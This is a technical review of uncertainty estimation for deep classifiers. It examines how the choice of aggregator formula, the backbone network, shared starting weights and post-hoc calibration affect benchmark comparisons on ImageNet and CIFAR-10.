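$$D=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde p_k\log\frac{\tilde p_k}{p^{(m)}_k}$$

The other two are variances. They take the variance of each class's probability, or of its logit, across the members and average it over the classes:

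$$V_p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Var}_m\big(p^{(m)}_k\big),\qquad V_z=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Var}_m\big(z^{(m)}_k\big)$$

All four equal zero when the members' outputs are identical.

The last aggregator, the Dempster-Shafer value, comes from evidential networks. It is $K/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, so it falls as the evidence grows. Mucsányi and colleagues extended it to other methods by using $\exp(z_k)+1$ as the parameter for class $k$, where $z_k$ is the logit. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for treating logits this way, by proving that an ordinary softmax classifier fits a simplified evidential framework in which the parameters are $\exp(z_k)$.

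Adding the same constant to every logit changes the Dempster-Shafer value without changing the probabilities. Logits of (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), but the Dempster-Shafer value is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.007 for the second. The standard cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not train the constant to reflect the amount of evidence.

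The study lists fourteen quantities, including these eleven formulas. The other three depend on the true distribution of labels for each image, which a deployer does not have.

### Two inputs that the formulas rank differently

Suppose an ensemble of three members chooses between two classes. On input 1, all three members output (0.5, 0.5). On input 2, they output (0.99, 0.01), (0.01, 0.99) and (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs.

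| Aggregator | Input 1 | Input 2 | More uncertain |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Entropy of the average | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 1 minus the maximum of the average | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.69 | 0.27 | Input 1 |
| 1 minus the mean maximum | 0.50 | 0.17 | Input 1 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.42 | Input 2 |
| Expected divergence | 0 | 1.08 | Input 2 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0 | 0.16 | Input 2 |

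For input 2, the mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction, 0.693, minus the mean entropy of the members. The two confident members have an entropy of 0.056 each and the undecided one has 0.693, so their mean is 0.268 and the mutual information is about 0.42. The mean maximum probability is (0.99 + 0.99 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.17.

The right order depends on what the user wants to do. If the aim is to avoid mistakes, a tie is sensible, because the ensemble gives its prediction an even chance of being right on either input. If the aim is to choose an input for an expert to label for further training, input 2 is better. Two confident members of the ensemble contradict each other on it, so a label would show that at least one of them was badly wrong.

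### How the formulas performed on ImageNet

As noted earlier, disagreement formulas were weak at detecting corrupted images, but how weak depended on the method. For the method with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer, mutual information and expected divergence did notably worse than the mean entropy of the members. For MC dropout, the disagreement formulas did about as well as the others on mildly corrupted images but did relatively worse as the corruption became more severe.

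A possible reason is that blur or noise removes detail that every ensemble member uses. The members all become less confident, which raises their mean entropy without necessarily making them disagree.

Other kinds of unfamiliar input can have the opposite effect. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) tested ensembles of small fully connected networks on tabular data. On a car fuel-consumption dataset, mutual information separated unfamiliar from familiar inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.008, so almost every unfamiliar input received a lower uncertainty than almost every familiar one. Far from their training data, the individual networks made highly confident but conflicting predictions, like the first two members on input 2. A deployer who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar input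 to expect therefore can't rely on either formula without testing it.

The choice of formula could also remove a method's lead. With its best aggregator, the shallow ensemble detected corrupted images better than any other distributional method on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues then scored it with the two parts of the entropy formula instead, using mutual information to detect corrupted images and mean entropy to predict human disagreement. Its performance fell to the level of the cross-entropy baseline on both tasks, although the networks were the same, and on CIFAR-10 it fell to that level or below. The other methods kept their best aggregators in this comparison, so it doesn't show how many of them would also have done worse.

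The shallow ensemble's design may explain part of the drop. Its output layers share a backbone and train together, so they can end up almost identical. On CIFAR-10, its average mutual information was 0.000 to three decimal places, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Their mean entropies were similar, at 0.076 and 0.084. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so small values don't lower it by themselves. But when the members are almost identical, incidental differences between them may determine the ranking.

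When the task was to predict which answers were correct, the choice of formula mattered more for some methods than for others. HET-XL's correctness AUROC barely depended on the formula, and disagreement formulas did as well as those for total uncertainty. For the deep ensemble, disagreement formulas were among the worst. Using mutual information, a disagreement formula, for every method would therefore have favored HET-XL over the deep ensemble for a reason unrelated to the quality of their average predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor guide to choosing the formula and that users should tune the choice.

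Some choices of formula make little difference because the formulas rank predictions in nearly the same order. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the predicted probability. For Bayesian networks and ensembles, Kendall's tau between the two was 0.86 to 0.98. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, the formulas agreed on 93% to 99% of pairs. But both formulas measure disagreement, so we can infer little from their similarity about the effect of replacing mutual information with mean entropy.

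### Crediting each method with its best formula

Researchers often propose a distributional method together with one particular formula, which may not suit the task. If each method keeps its original formula, a poor score could come from either the method or the formula. Mucsányi and colleagues tried many formulas (aggregators) and used the best one for each method to remove this confounder. That choice suits a study of how much useful information a method's probabilities contain.

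Each deterministic method, by contrast, had one "canonical" score, except DDU, which used its feature density to detect corrupted images and its best-performing aggregator on other tasks. Yet even a single probability vector can be scored in more than one way. For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have entropies of 0.69 and 0.95, so the second is more uncertain by entropy. One minus the maximum probability gives 0.5 and 0.4, so the first is more uncertain by that score. The study could have let the baseline use the better of these two scores as well.

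It also matters which data was used to choose the aggregator. Choosing on validation images and scoring on separate test images is ordinary tuning, but choosing on the test images makes the reported score too optimistic. The paper specifies validation data for the training settings but not for the choice of aggregator. The code documentation describes plotting tools that retrieve logged results and, in at least one comparison, use the "best-performing" estimator for most methods. This suggests that the choice was based on test results but doesn't prove it.

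We can roughly bound the possible inflation by assuming that fourteen aggregators are equally good and that each measured score differs from the true one by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the fourteen measured scores is then, on average, about $1.70\,\sigma$ above the true score. For the eleven formulas that need no true label distribution, the average excess is $1.59\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is the sampling error of about 0.002 estimated earlier for AUROC on ImageNet, $1.70\,\sigma$ is 0.0034, or about a quarter of the 0.014 within which most methods matched the baseline.

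The real inflation should be smaller, because all the aggregators use the same predictions on the same images and their errors tend to move together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected excess becomes

$$1.70\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this is $0.54\,\sigma$, or about 0.001. Averaging over five random seeds would reduce the noise from training but not the noise from the choice of test images, which all the seeds share.

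Selection noise is therefore too small to explain most of the differences between methods. Real differences between formulas matter more to the claim of saturation. Choosing the best formula helps most when a method's usual formula suits the task poorly, so it can narrow the gaps between methods. The benchmark reported its narrow range of AUROCs after making this choice for each method, so a deployer who uses a method's original formula without testing others could see larger differences.

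Fewer formulas work for calibration, because ECE requires an uncertainty score that can be read as a probability of error. Mucsányi and colleagues used only the three maximum-probability aggregators for it, because they considered them the only ones restricted to values between 0 and 1. The variance of the probabilities and the Dempster-Shafer value also stay in that range, but neither estimates a probability of error. With 1,000 classes the variance can't exceed 0.001, so using 1 minus the variance as a confidence would give every prediction a confidence of at least 99.9%.

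The choice among the three formulas can affect calibration. The mean of the members' maximum probabilities is never lower than the maximum of their ordinary average, and on input 2 the two are 0.83 and 0.50. Switching between them can therefore change the same ensemble's stated confidence. An underconfident ensemble could get a lower ECE by using the mean maximum, without any calibration on held-out data. The baseline has only one probability vector, so all three formulas give the same number.

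### Matching the formula to the task

An alternative to trying every formula is to derive one from the task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, did this by starting from the loss that a wrong or imprecise prediction incurs. Let $L(q,p)$ be the expected loss from predicting $q$ when the true probabilities are $p$. Treating each member's output in turn as the truth gives

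$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}L\big(\bar p,p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}L\big(p^{(m)},p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\Big[L\big(\bar p,p^{(m)}\big)-L\big(p^{(m)},p^{(m)}\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total is the expected loss from predicting the average. The aleatoric part is the expected loss that would remain if the forecaster knew the true probabilities, and the epistemic part is how much that knowledge would reduce the loss. Each proper scoring rule produces its own three measures. In the table, "mean" is the average over the members, and $\hat y$ is the most probable class of $\bar p$. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

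| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $H(\bar p)$ | mean of $H(p)$ | mutual information |
| Brier | $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | mean of $1-\sum_k p_k^2$ | mean of $\sum_k(\bar p_k-p_k)^2$ |
| Zero-one | $1-\max_k\bar p_k$ | mean of $1-\max_k p_k$ | mean of $\max_k p_k-p_{\hat y}$ |

Six of the eleven formulas from the 2024 study belong to this family. Five appear in the table, and the sixth, the variance of the probabilities, is the Brier measure of epistemic uncertainty divided by the number of classes.

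For selective prediction, the theory identifies expected loss as the single best uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), a later version of the work, considers the curve of average loss on the answered cases against coverage, and proves that the expected area under it is smallest when the model answers cases in order of expected loss, lowest first. This is because the first case answered counts towards the average at every level of coverage, while the last counts only at full coverage. With three cases, the first has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33, so the smallest expected loss should receive the largest weight.

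If the ensemble's probabilities match the true probabilities, the expected loss on each case equals its total uncertainty under the same loss. AUAC measures accuracy, which corresponds to the zero-one loss, so the best ranking uses 1 minus the largest averaged probability. Ranking by entropy can be worse. In the three-class example, a model using entropy would answer (0.5, 0.5, 0) before (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although the first prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong and the second only 40%.

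Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier tested this on forest-cover data with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. For each of the three losses, ranking by the matching total uncertainty worked best, and the effect was clearest for the zero-one loss. This is consistent with the 2026 ImageNet benchmark, where the Laplace approximation improved when the score was 1 minus the maximum predicted probability instead of entropy.

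The proof depends on good probabilities, which real networks don't always provide. For example, HET-XL's disagreement formulas predicted correctness just as well as its formulas for total uncertainty. Still, the theorem supports total uncertainty as a sound default, so a deployer doesn't have to search through fourteen options. It also casts doubt on the common practice of judging epistemic measures by selective prediction, because total uncertainty is the right criterion for that task.

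No comparable theorem covers the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence there is experimental. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared the three epistemic measures on three sets of unfamiliar images: CIFAR-100 (other objects), Places365 (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives the AUROCs for the log-loss measure (mutual information) and the zero-one measure.

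| Unfamiliar images | Method | Mutual information | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | MC dropout | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 0.860 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace approximation | 0.845 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | MC dropout | 0.837 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Deep ensemble | 0.856 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Laplace approximation | 0.863 | 0.825 |
| SVHN | MC dropout | 0.835 | 0.701 |
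| SVHN | Deep ensemble | 0.872 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace approximation | 0.865 | 0.826 |

Mutual information performed best in every row, and the Brier measure was a close second. The formula also changed the ranking of the methods. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the deep ensemble beat the Laplace approximation under mutual information but lost to it under the zero-one measure. Changing the formula shifted the deep ensemble's AUROC by about 0.10, three times the gap between the best and worst methods under mutual information on CIFAR-100.

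These results don't contradict the ImageNet findings on corrupted images. The table compares only measures of epistemic uncertainty, whereas the ImageNet comparison also included mean entropy and other kinds of formula. The unfamiliar images used for the table also showed other subjects instead of damaged versions of familiar ones. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier warn that the best measure may depend on the type of shift. Conventions also vary. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) detects unfamiliar images with the maximum of the average, which it describes as standard practice, but calls mutual information more informative for that purpose.

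The zero-one measure did best in active learning, where a model selects which examples a person should label next. It equals zero whenever all the members favour the same class, even if one is 51% confident and another 99%. It is therefore weak at detecting unfamiliar images, but it directs labelling to examples for which the members predict different classes. In experiments with handwritten digits, clothing and medical images, it needed fewer labels than the other measures to reach a given accuracy.

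A study can also commit to one formula because it fits the research question. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested whether disagreement among five networks could identify images unsuitable for automatic triage, so it used mutual information as its primary score and the variance and maximum probability as secondary comparisons. Having one primary score avoids the inflated results that come from reporting the best of many. But if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, the better score according to the theorem is 1 minus the maximum of the networks' average probabilities. When all five networks give a nodule a 50% probability of being malignant, the mutual information is zero, so ranking by it would make the nodule one of the first cases answered automatically. Ranking by 1 minus the maximum would make it one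 of the first cases sent to a doctor.

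## What comparing methods on one backbone can hide

A benchmark score also depends on the network to which a method is applied. Mucsányi and colleagues fitted all eighteen of their ImageNet methods to the same ResNet-50, so their results show how much the choice of method matters for that network. Someone deploying a different network needs to know whether the choice matters as much there.

### What a shared backbone controls for

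If two methods run on different networks, a gap between their scores may come from the networks, for example because one is more accurate. A shared backbone removes this explanation. In the ImageNet experiments, the methods had the same architecture, starting weights and training schedule. Most also had about the same capacity, but the deep ensemble had about five times as much because it used five networks. Sharing a backbone controls for accuracy only partly, because a method can change accuracy during training, as EDL and PostNet did.

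A simple model shows what such a design leaves out. Write the score of method $m$ on backbone $b$ as

$$s_{mb}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_b+\gamma_{mb}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the average effect of the method, $\beta_b$ the average effect of the backbone, and $\gamma_{mb}$ whatever is specific to the combination. On one backbone, the difference between two methods is

$$s_{1b}-s_{2b}=(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)+(\gamma_{1b}-\gamma_{2b})$$

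Comparing methods on one backbone cancels the backbone's own effect, which is the purpose of the design. The measured difference still combines the average difference between the methods across backbones with an effect specific to this backbone, and only tests on more backbones can separate the two. Suppose a method adds 0.02 to the AUROC of one network, subtracts 0.02 from that of another, and makes no difference to a third. A benchmark on the third network would show a tie with the baseline, even though the method changes AUROC on the other two.

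### 523 networks scored by their softmax confidence

Galil and colleagues instead varied the network, comparing 523 ImageNet classifiers that others had trained and published. Most of their comparisons used the same uncertainty score for every classifier, based on the softmax probability of the predicted class, so most differences in the results come from the networks' architecture and training.

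These differences were large. One vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and processes them with the transformer architecture used in language models, reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, reached neither level at any coverage. A network can miss a 95% target at every coverage only if wrong answers remain common among its most confident predictions. Declining more cases then removes right answers along with wrong ones, and accuracy on the rest stops improving.

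EfficientNet-V2-XL did better than the transformer ViT-B/32-SAM on the usual measures, with higher accuracy and a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve, which is equivalent to a higher AUAC. Yet ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, so a deployer who must get 95% of answers right would have to pick it despite its lower AUAC. The claim that selective prediction is saturated rests on AUAC, but close AUAC scores don't show that two systems can meet the same accuracy requirement.

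Neither architecture nor the amount of training data explains the best results. ViTs trained with other recipes did worse than the best ones, even with similar amounts of data, and some of the successful ViTs had no pretraining. Plex L is a large ViT pretrained on four billion images, partly with the aim of producing good uncertainty estimates. Its correctness AUROC was 0.877, while the best network in the study, ViT-L/16-384, reached 0.885 with fewer parameters. Eighteen ViTs pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k outperformed Plex L, including two with only 22 and 36 million parameters. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings and found no clear reason for the differences. A deployer therefore has to test the particular trained network rather than rely on the name of its architecture.

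One change in training that consistently helped was distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Among pairs of networks that differed only in one aspect of training, distillation improved AUROC and ECE more than adversarial training, pretraining on a larger dataset or semi-supervised learning did. It helped even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both scores. In one set of experiments, networks with some parts removed learned from the complete originals and ended up with better uncertainty estimates than their teachers. A benchmark that starts every method from the same trained network cannot detect these gains, because they arise before the uncertainty method is applied.

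Temperature scaling is one method whose effect depends on the network. It usually improved AUROC and selective prediction as well as calibration, even though it never changes a predicted class. It can change the order of the confidences when there are three or more classes, though not when there are two. Suppose two images have logits (1, 0, −10) and (1.5, 0, 0). At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69, so the first prediction is more confident. At a temperature of 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.91, and the order reverses. The lower temperature gives more weight to the gap between the top two classes and less to the number of other plausible classes.

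Networks that gained AUROC tended to be those with a fitted temperature below 1, which makes probabilities more extreme, while those with a temperature above 1 were more likely to lose AUROC. This may be one reason temperature scaling only matched the baseline's AUROC in the 2024 study and had a lower AUAC than the baseline in the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Temperature scaling also sometimes made ECE worse, because it is fitted to minimize cross-entropy, and lowering cross-entropy can raise ECE.

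Galil and colleagues also tested MC dropout with 30 passes per image. It consistently lowered AUROC and selective performance compared with the ordinary softmax confidence of the same networks. However, the MC dropout runs used entropy instead of the maximum probability. Entropy can rank cases worse when the aim is to avoid mistakes, so dropout itself may account for only part of the decline.

### Relationships that change sign

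Across the 523 networks, AUROC and ECE had a rank correlation of −0.44. Lower ECE means better calibration, so networks that ranked their predictions better also tended to be better calibrated. The correlation was stronger among the 33 ResNets, at −0.74. Among 28 XCiTs, a family of transformers, it was +0.76, so networks that ranked their predictions better tended to be worse calibrated.

The effect of size also depended on the family. In the convolutional DLA family, larger networks had better AUROC but worse ECE, while larger XCiTs had worse AUROC but better ECE. When all families were pooled, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or parameter count, although most individual families showed a strong correlation, either positive or negative.

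Choosing a ResNet by AUROC also tends to select a well-calibrated network, but choosing an XCiT this way usually selects a badly calibrated one. Someone who had only worked with ResNets could miss this. Conclusions about uncertainty methods drawn from a single ResNet-50 carry the same risk, although these correlations compare networks and don't measure how methods behave on them.

### Whether the 523 networks corroborate saturation

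Mucsányi and colleagues wrote that their finding of saturation and readiness for deployment corroborates the results of Galil and colleagues. The two studies agree that some systems estimate uncertainty very well. The best-calibrated of the 523 networks that Galil and colleagues tested, a small ViT, had an ECE of 0.0054 on ImageNet. This supports the view that a well-chosen ordinary network can be enough for some uses.

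Saturation is a stronger claim, since it means the top performers are tied near the ceiling. Galil and colleagues reported that a subset of ViTs was far ahead of all other networks on every metric they used. The choice of network therefore still made a large difference in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a saturated benchmark. The ViT that reached 99% accuracy also had to decline 53% of the images to do so.

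The studies are compatible if the claim covers only the choice of method on a fixed backbone. Mucsányi and colleagues pointed out that they had compared methods on one backbone, whereas the earlier study had compared architectures. Neither design shows how method and architecture interact, because that requires testing several methods on several architectures.

### Methods on other networks

An early benchmark, UIMNET, varied both the training method and the backbone, though on a small scale. In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) tested eight training methods on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They combined each method with six general uncertainty measures and, where one existed, the measure proposed with that method. They grouped ImageNet's classes by visual similarity, trained on 266 of them and used another 266 as unfamiliar classes. Because both sets of classes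 come from ImageNet, incidental differences between datasets give a network little help in telling the sets apart.

Only one method systematically beat an ordinary calibrated network. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains a single network to classify several different images at once. At test time, the network receives several copies of the same image and averages its answers to make a prediction. A single MIMO network matched an ensemble of ordinary networks at separating familiar from unfamiliar classes, but only if it had enough capacity. That condition makes sense, because MIMO has to fit several classifiers into one network. A benchmark with only one backbone could have missed MIMO's advantage if the backbone was small, or its need for capacity if the backbone was large. UIMNET is now mainly of historical interest, since it used only two convolutional networks from the same family.

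*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library and tests several methods on a newer backbone, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table converts the paper's areas under the risk-coverage curve to AUAC. Its last column gives the AUROC for detecting images very different from ImageNet's. The packed ensemble places several smaller networks inside one.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUAC | Coverage at 95% accuracy | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
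|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single network | 80.7% | 0.01 | 0.950 | 64.2% | 0.908 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.01 | 0.950 | 64.2% | 0.904 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.2% | 0.03 | 0.956 | 67.6% | 0.921 |
| Deep ensemble, temperature scaling | 82.2% | 0.01 | 0.956 | 67.9% | 0.912 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.2% | 0.01 | 0.945 | 62.0% | 0.898 |
| MIMO | 80.6% | 0.02 | 0.952 | 65.7% | 0.891 |

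Lafage and colleagues label the ECE values as percentages, but the values are too small to be percentages and are only plausible as fractions. On 50,000 images, sampling noise would give even a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of a few tenths of a percent.

As on ResNet-50, the AUACs on this transformer are close, with all six rows within 0.011 of one another. Test-time augmentation, which is not in the table, averages predictions over altered copies of an image. It did much worse, reducing accuracy to 75.1% and AUAC to 0.78. MIMO's results differ from those in UIMNET. On ViT-B/16, it did worse than the deep ensemble on every score in the table except the uncorrected ECE, and worse than the single network at detecting very unfamiliar images. The two benchmarks used different unfamiliar images and training procedures, so the backbone is only one possible cause of the difference.

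Even on one backbone, the value of temperature scaling depended on the method it was added to and on the task. It had almost no effect on the single network, which was already well calibrated. It reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.03 to 0.01, but also reduced the ensemble's AUROC for very unfamiliar images.

As a rough comparison, coverage at 95% accuracy varied much more across networks than across methods. It ranged from 62% to 68% for the methods in the table, and from 0 to at least 80% for the networks that Galil and colleagues tested. The wider range compares extremes among hundreds of networks with different accuracies, so a typical change of network would affect coverage much less. Still, a deployer who is free to choose the network should compare several trained ones before spending much effort on uncertainty methods for one of them.

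### Rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues used a second backbone, but only with a second dataset. They repeated their experiments on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet 28-10 and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings of methods, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Metric | Rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---:|
| ECE | 0.61 |
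| AUAC | 0.53 |
| Correctness AUROC | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic score for correctness | 0.36 |
| Detecting corrupted images (AUROC) | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 0.22 |
| Brier score for correctness | 0.16 |
| Agreement with human uncertainty | 0.08 |

For nine of the thirteen metrics, the correlation between method rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less. The best method also differed between the two datasets on nine metrics. Rankings on the main metrics of predictive uncertainty were among the more stable, but even for ECE, the CIFAR-10 ranking only moderately predicts the ImageNet ranking.

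These correlations don't show how much the backbone contributes, because the dataset, architecture and training recipe all changed together. For most methods, the CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and trained for another 50 epochs with a different optimizer and an effective batch size of 2,048. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time, for instance by testing two architectures on ImageNet with the same recipe.

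Near-ties could lower the correlations as well. If the differences between methods are small, random variation affects their order on each dataset. A standard formula for this effect is

$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_1q_2},$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the variance in the scores that reflect real differences between methods on each dataset. If both shares were 0.7, rankings that truly agreed perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.7. The low correlations are therefore partly what one would expect if many methods perform almost equally well. This is a less likely explanation for detecting corrupted images, on which the methods differed clearly.

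On CIFAR-10, the distributional methods, which need more compute, tended to predict correctness better than the deterministic ones, and the deep ensemble came first on two versions of the selective-prediction score that adjust for accuracy. On ImageNet, the ensemble had little or no advantage over the baseline in correctness AUROC. The change of dataset could explain this difference, but so could the networks' different starting points.

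### Ensembles that start from the same weights

A deep ensemble helps because its members make different mistakes. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $M$ members has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With five members and a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by 40%. With a correlation of 0.9, it reduces the variance by only 8%, and by at most 10% however many members are added.

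The members of the original deep ensembles differed because they started from different random weights, but this is probably not true of Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet ensemble. They describe its five members as independently trained and don't explain how the members started in the README for an earlier version of their code. But in the paper's training appendix, they give one published ResNet-50 checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights, as the starting point on ImageNet. That checkpoint already sorts images into the same 1,000 classes, so the members could even have kept its last layer. In that case, they would have differed only through randomness in the later training, such as the order of the images.

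In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) measured how much worse an ensemble performs when its members all start from the same checkpoint. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s, or continued training them, on 19 new image-classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Each ensemble could have up to 15 members.

| Source of differences between members | Average accuracy |
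|---|---:|
| Single network | 70.6% |
| One checkpoint, different random seeds | 74.9% |
| One checkpoint, different training settings | 75.6% |
| Checkpoints pretrained from different random weights | 76.5% |
| The same, plus checkpoints pretrained on parts of the data | 76.8% |

Ensembles from one checkpoint were far more accurate than a single network, and pretraining the members separately added another 1.6 points over using different seeds. The separately pretrained networks also had several learning-rate schedules, so it is fairer to compare them with networks from one checkpoint trained with different settings, which reduces the gain to 0.9 points. The difference was larger on altered versions of ImageNet, where members pretrained on different parts of the data had an average accuracy 2.2 points higher than members with one checkpoint and different settings. These results concern accuracy,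 so they don't show how much ECE or correctness AUROC would change.

There is similar evidence from other kinds of model. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that ensembles of BERT, a pretrained language model, tend to improve only slightly when their members differ just in fine-tuning seed. The fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the initial ones. Adding enough noise to separate them makes the members more diverse but also less accurate.

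Distance between weights can be a misleading measure of an ensemble's diversity, however. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) examined adapters, small trainable modules added to a pretrained network, in models that predict brain activity. The weight changes from two random seeds were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but the resulting changes in predictions correlated at 0.93. Ensembles that varied only the seed stopped improving at about 12 members, while a member with a different backbone still added accuracy. Deployers should therefore judge diversity by comparing the members' predictions rather than their weights.

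The source of randomness between models matters more when fine-tuning a pretrained model than when training from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests a way to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels, using how often pairs of models agree. For fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, the estimates were consistently most accurate when the copies differed in their random initialization. For ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, the pattern of agreement that the method requires appeared with any source of randomness. Members of an ensemble that keeps every layer of its checkpoint can't differ in random initialization, because no layer is randomly initialized.

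The effect may be smaller in the 2024 study because its networks trained for 50 epochs on all of ImageNet. That is far more training than in typical fine-tuning on a small dataset, so the members had more opportunity to diverge. The ViT ensemble offers an indirect comparison, because Lafage and colleagues describe repeating the whole pipeline, including pretraining, for each of its three members. It reduced the average error rate on answered cases by about 11%, from 5.0% to 4.4%. Ten ResNet-50s achieved about the same relative reduction in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Separate pretraining may explain why three ViTs achieved a reduction similar to that of ten ResNet-50s, but the architectures and training data also differed.

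Starting weights can also affect how uncertainty is divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) tested whether each estimate responds to its own kind of uncertainty and ignores the other. They varied the amount of training data to change epistemic uncertainty and randomly altered labels to change aleatoric uncertainty. For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate responded only to epistemic uncertainty, but the aleatoric estimate responded to both kinds. Fine-tuned models behaved differently from models trained from scratch.

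De Jong and colleagues also argue that a high correlation between the two estimates need not mean a method has failed to separate them, because the true uncertainties may be correlated in the data. Mucsányi and colleagues had already partly addressed this objection by estimating that the unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45, but they based that estimate on their own networks, and a different ensemble could give a different figure. The finding that no method separates the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore less secure for ensembles trained from scratch.

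Other methods may have been at a disadvantage too. On ImageNet, DDU had to add its constraint on feature distances to a network that had already learned its features without it. This could partly explain why DDU detected corrupted images poorly, although 50 epochs may have been enough for the features to adapt.

The 2024 study is a realistic guide to what an ensemble will add for deployers who fine-tune several copies of one public checkpoint. It is less informative about ensembles of separately pretrained networks, which need not cost more to build because public repositories offer many checkpoints for the same task. A deployer considering an ensemble can fine-tune different checkpoints and compare their ensemble with one built from an equal number of fine-tuned copies of the best checkpoint.

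## Post-hoc calibration tested in nearly 2,000 experiments

The 2024 comparison of nineteen methods included only one post-hoc calibration method, temperature scaling. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more elaborate corrections do better by comparing dozens of them on the stored predictions of existing classifiers.

Each experiment uses one trained classifier and one dataset. Berta and colleagues fit a calibration method to the classifier's probabilities on held-out cases, then score the corrected probabilities on test cases. The methods need only probabilities and labels, so a deployer could use them without access to the classifier's internals.

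*CalArena* contains 1,791 experiments, divided into seven benchmarks by type of data, generation of classifier and number of classes. Of these, 1,750 use tabular data, meaning rows of features such as a patient's measurements, and their classifiers include logistic regression, ensembles of decision trees and neural networks. The other 41 use images, eight of them from ImageNet. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about tabular classifiers than about deep image networks.

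### Ranking methods by improvement in Brier score

Berta and colleagues rank the methods by how much they lower the Brier score, whose expected value is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. If $f$ is the classifier and $g$ the correction, the improvement is

$$\text{Brier}(f)-\text{Brier}(g\circ f)=\big[\text{Cal}(f)-\text{Cal}(g\circ f)\big]-\big[\text{Ref}(g\circ f)-\text{Ref}(f)\big]$$

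The second bracket can't be negative. The correction receives only a probability vector, so it can't separate cases to which the classifier gives the same vector. But it can give the same output to cases that the classifier had separated, which raises the refinement error. If the expected Brier score falls, the calibration error must therefore have fallen by at least as much.

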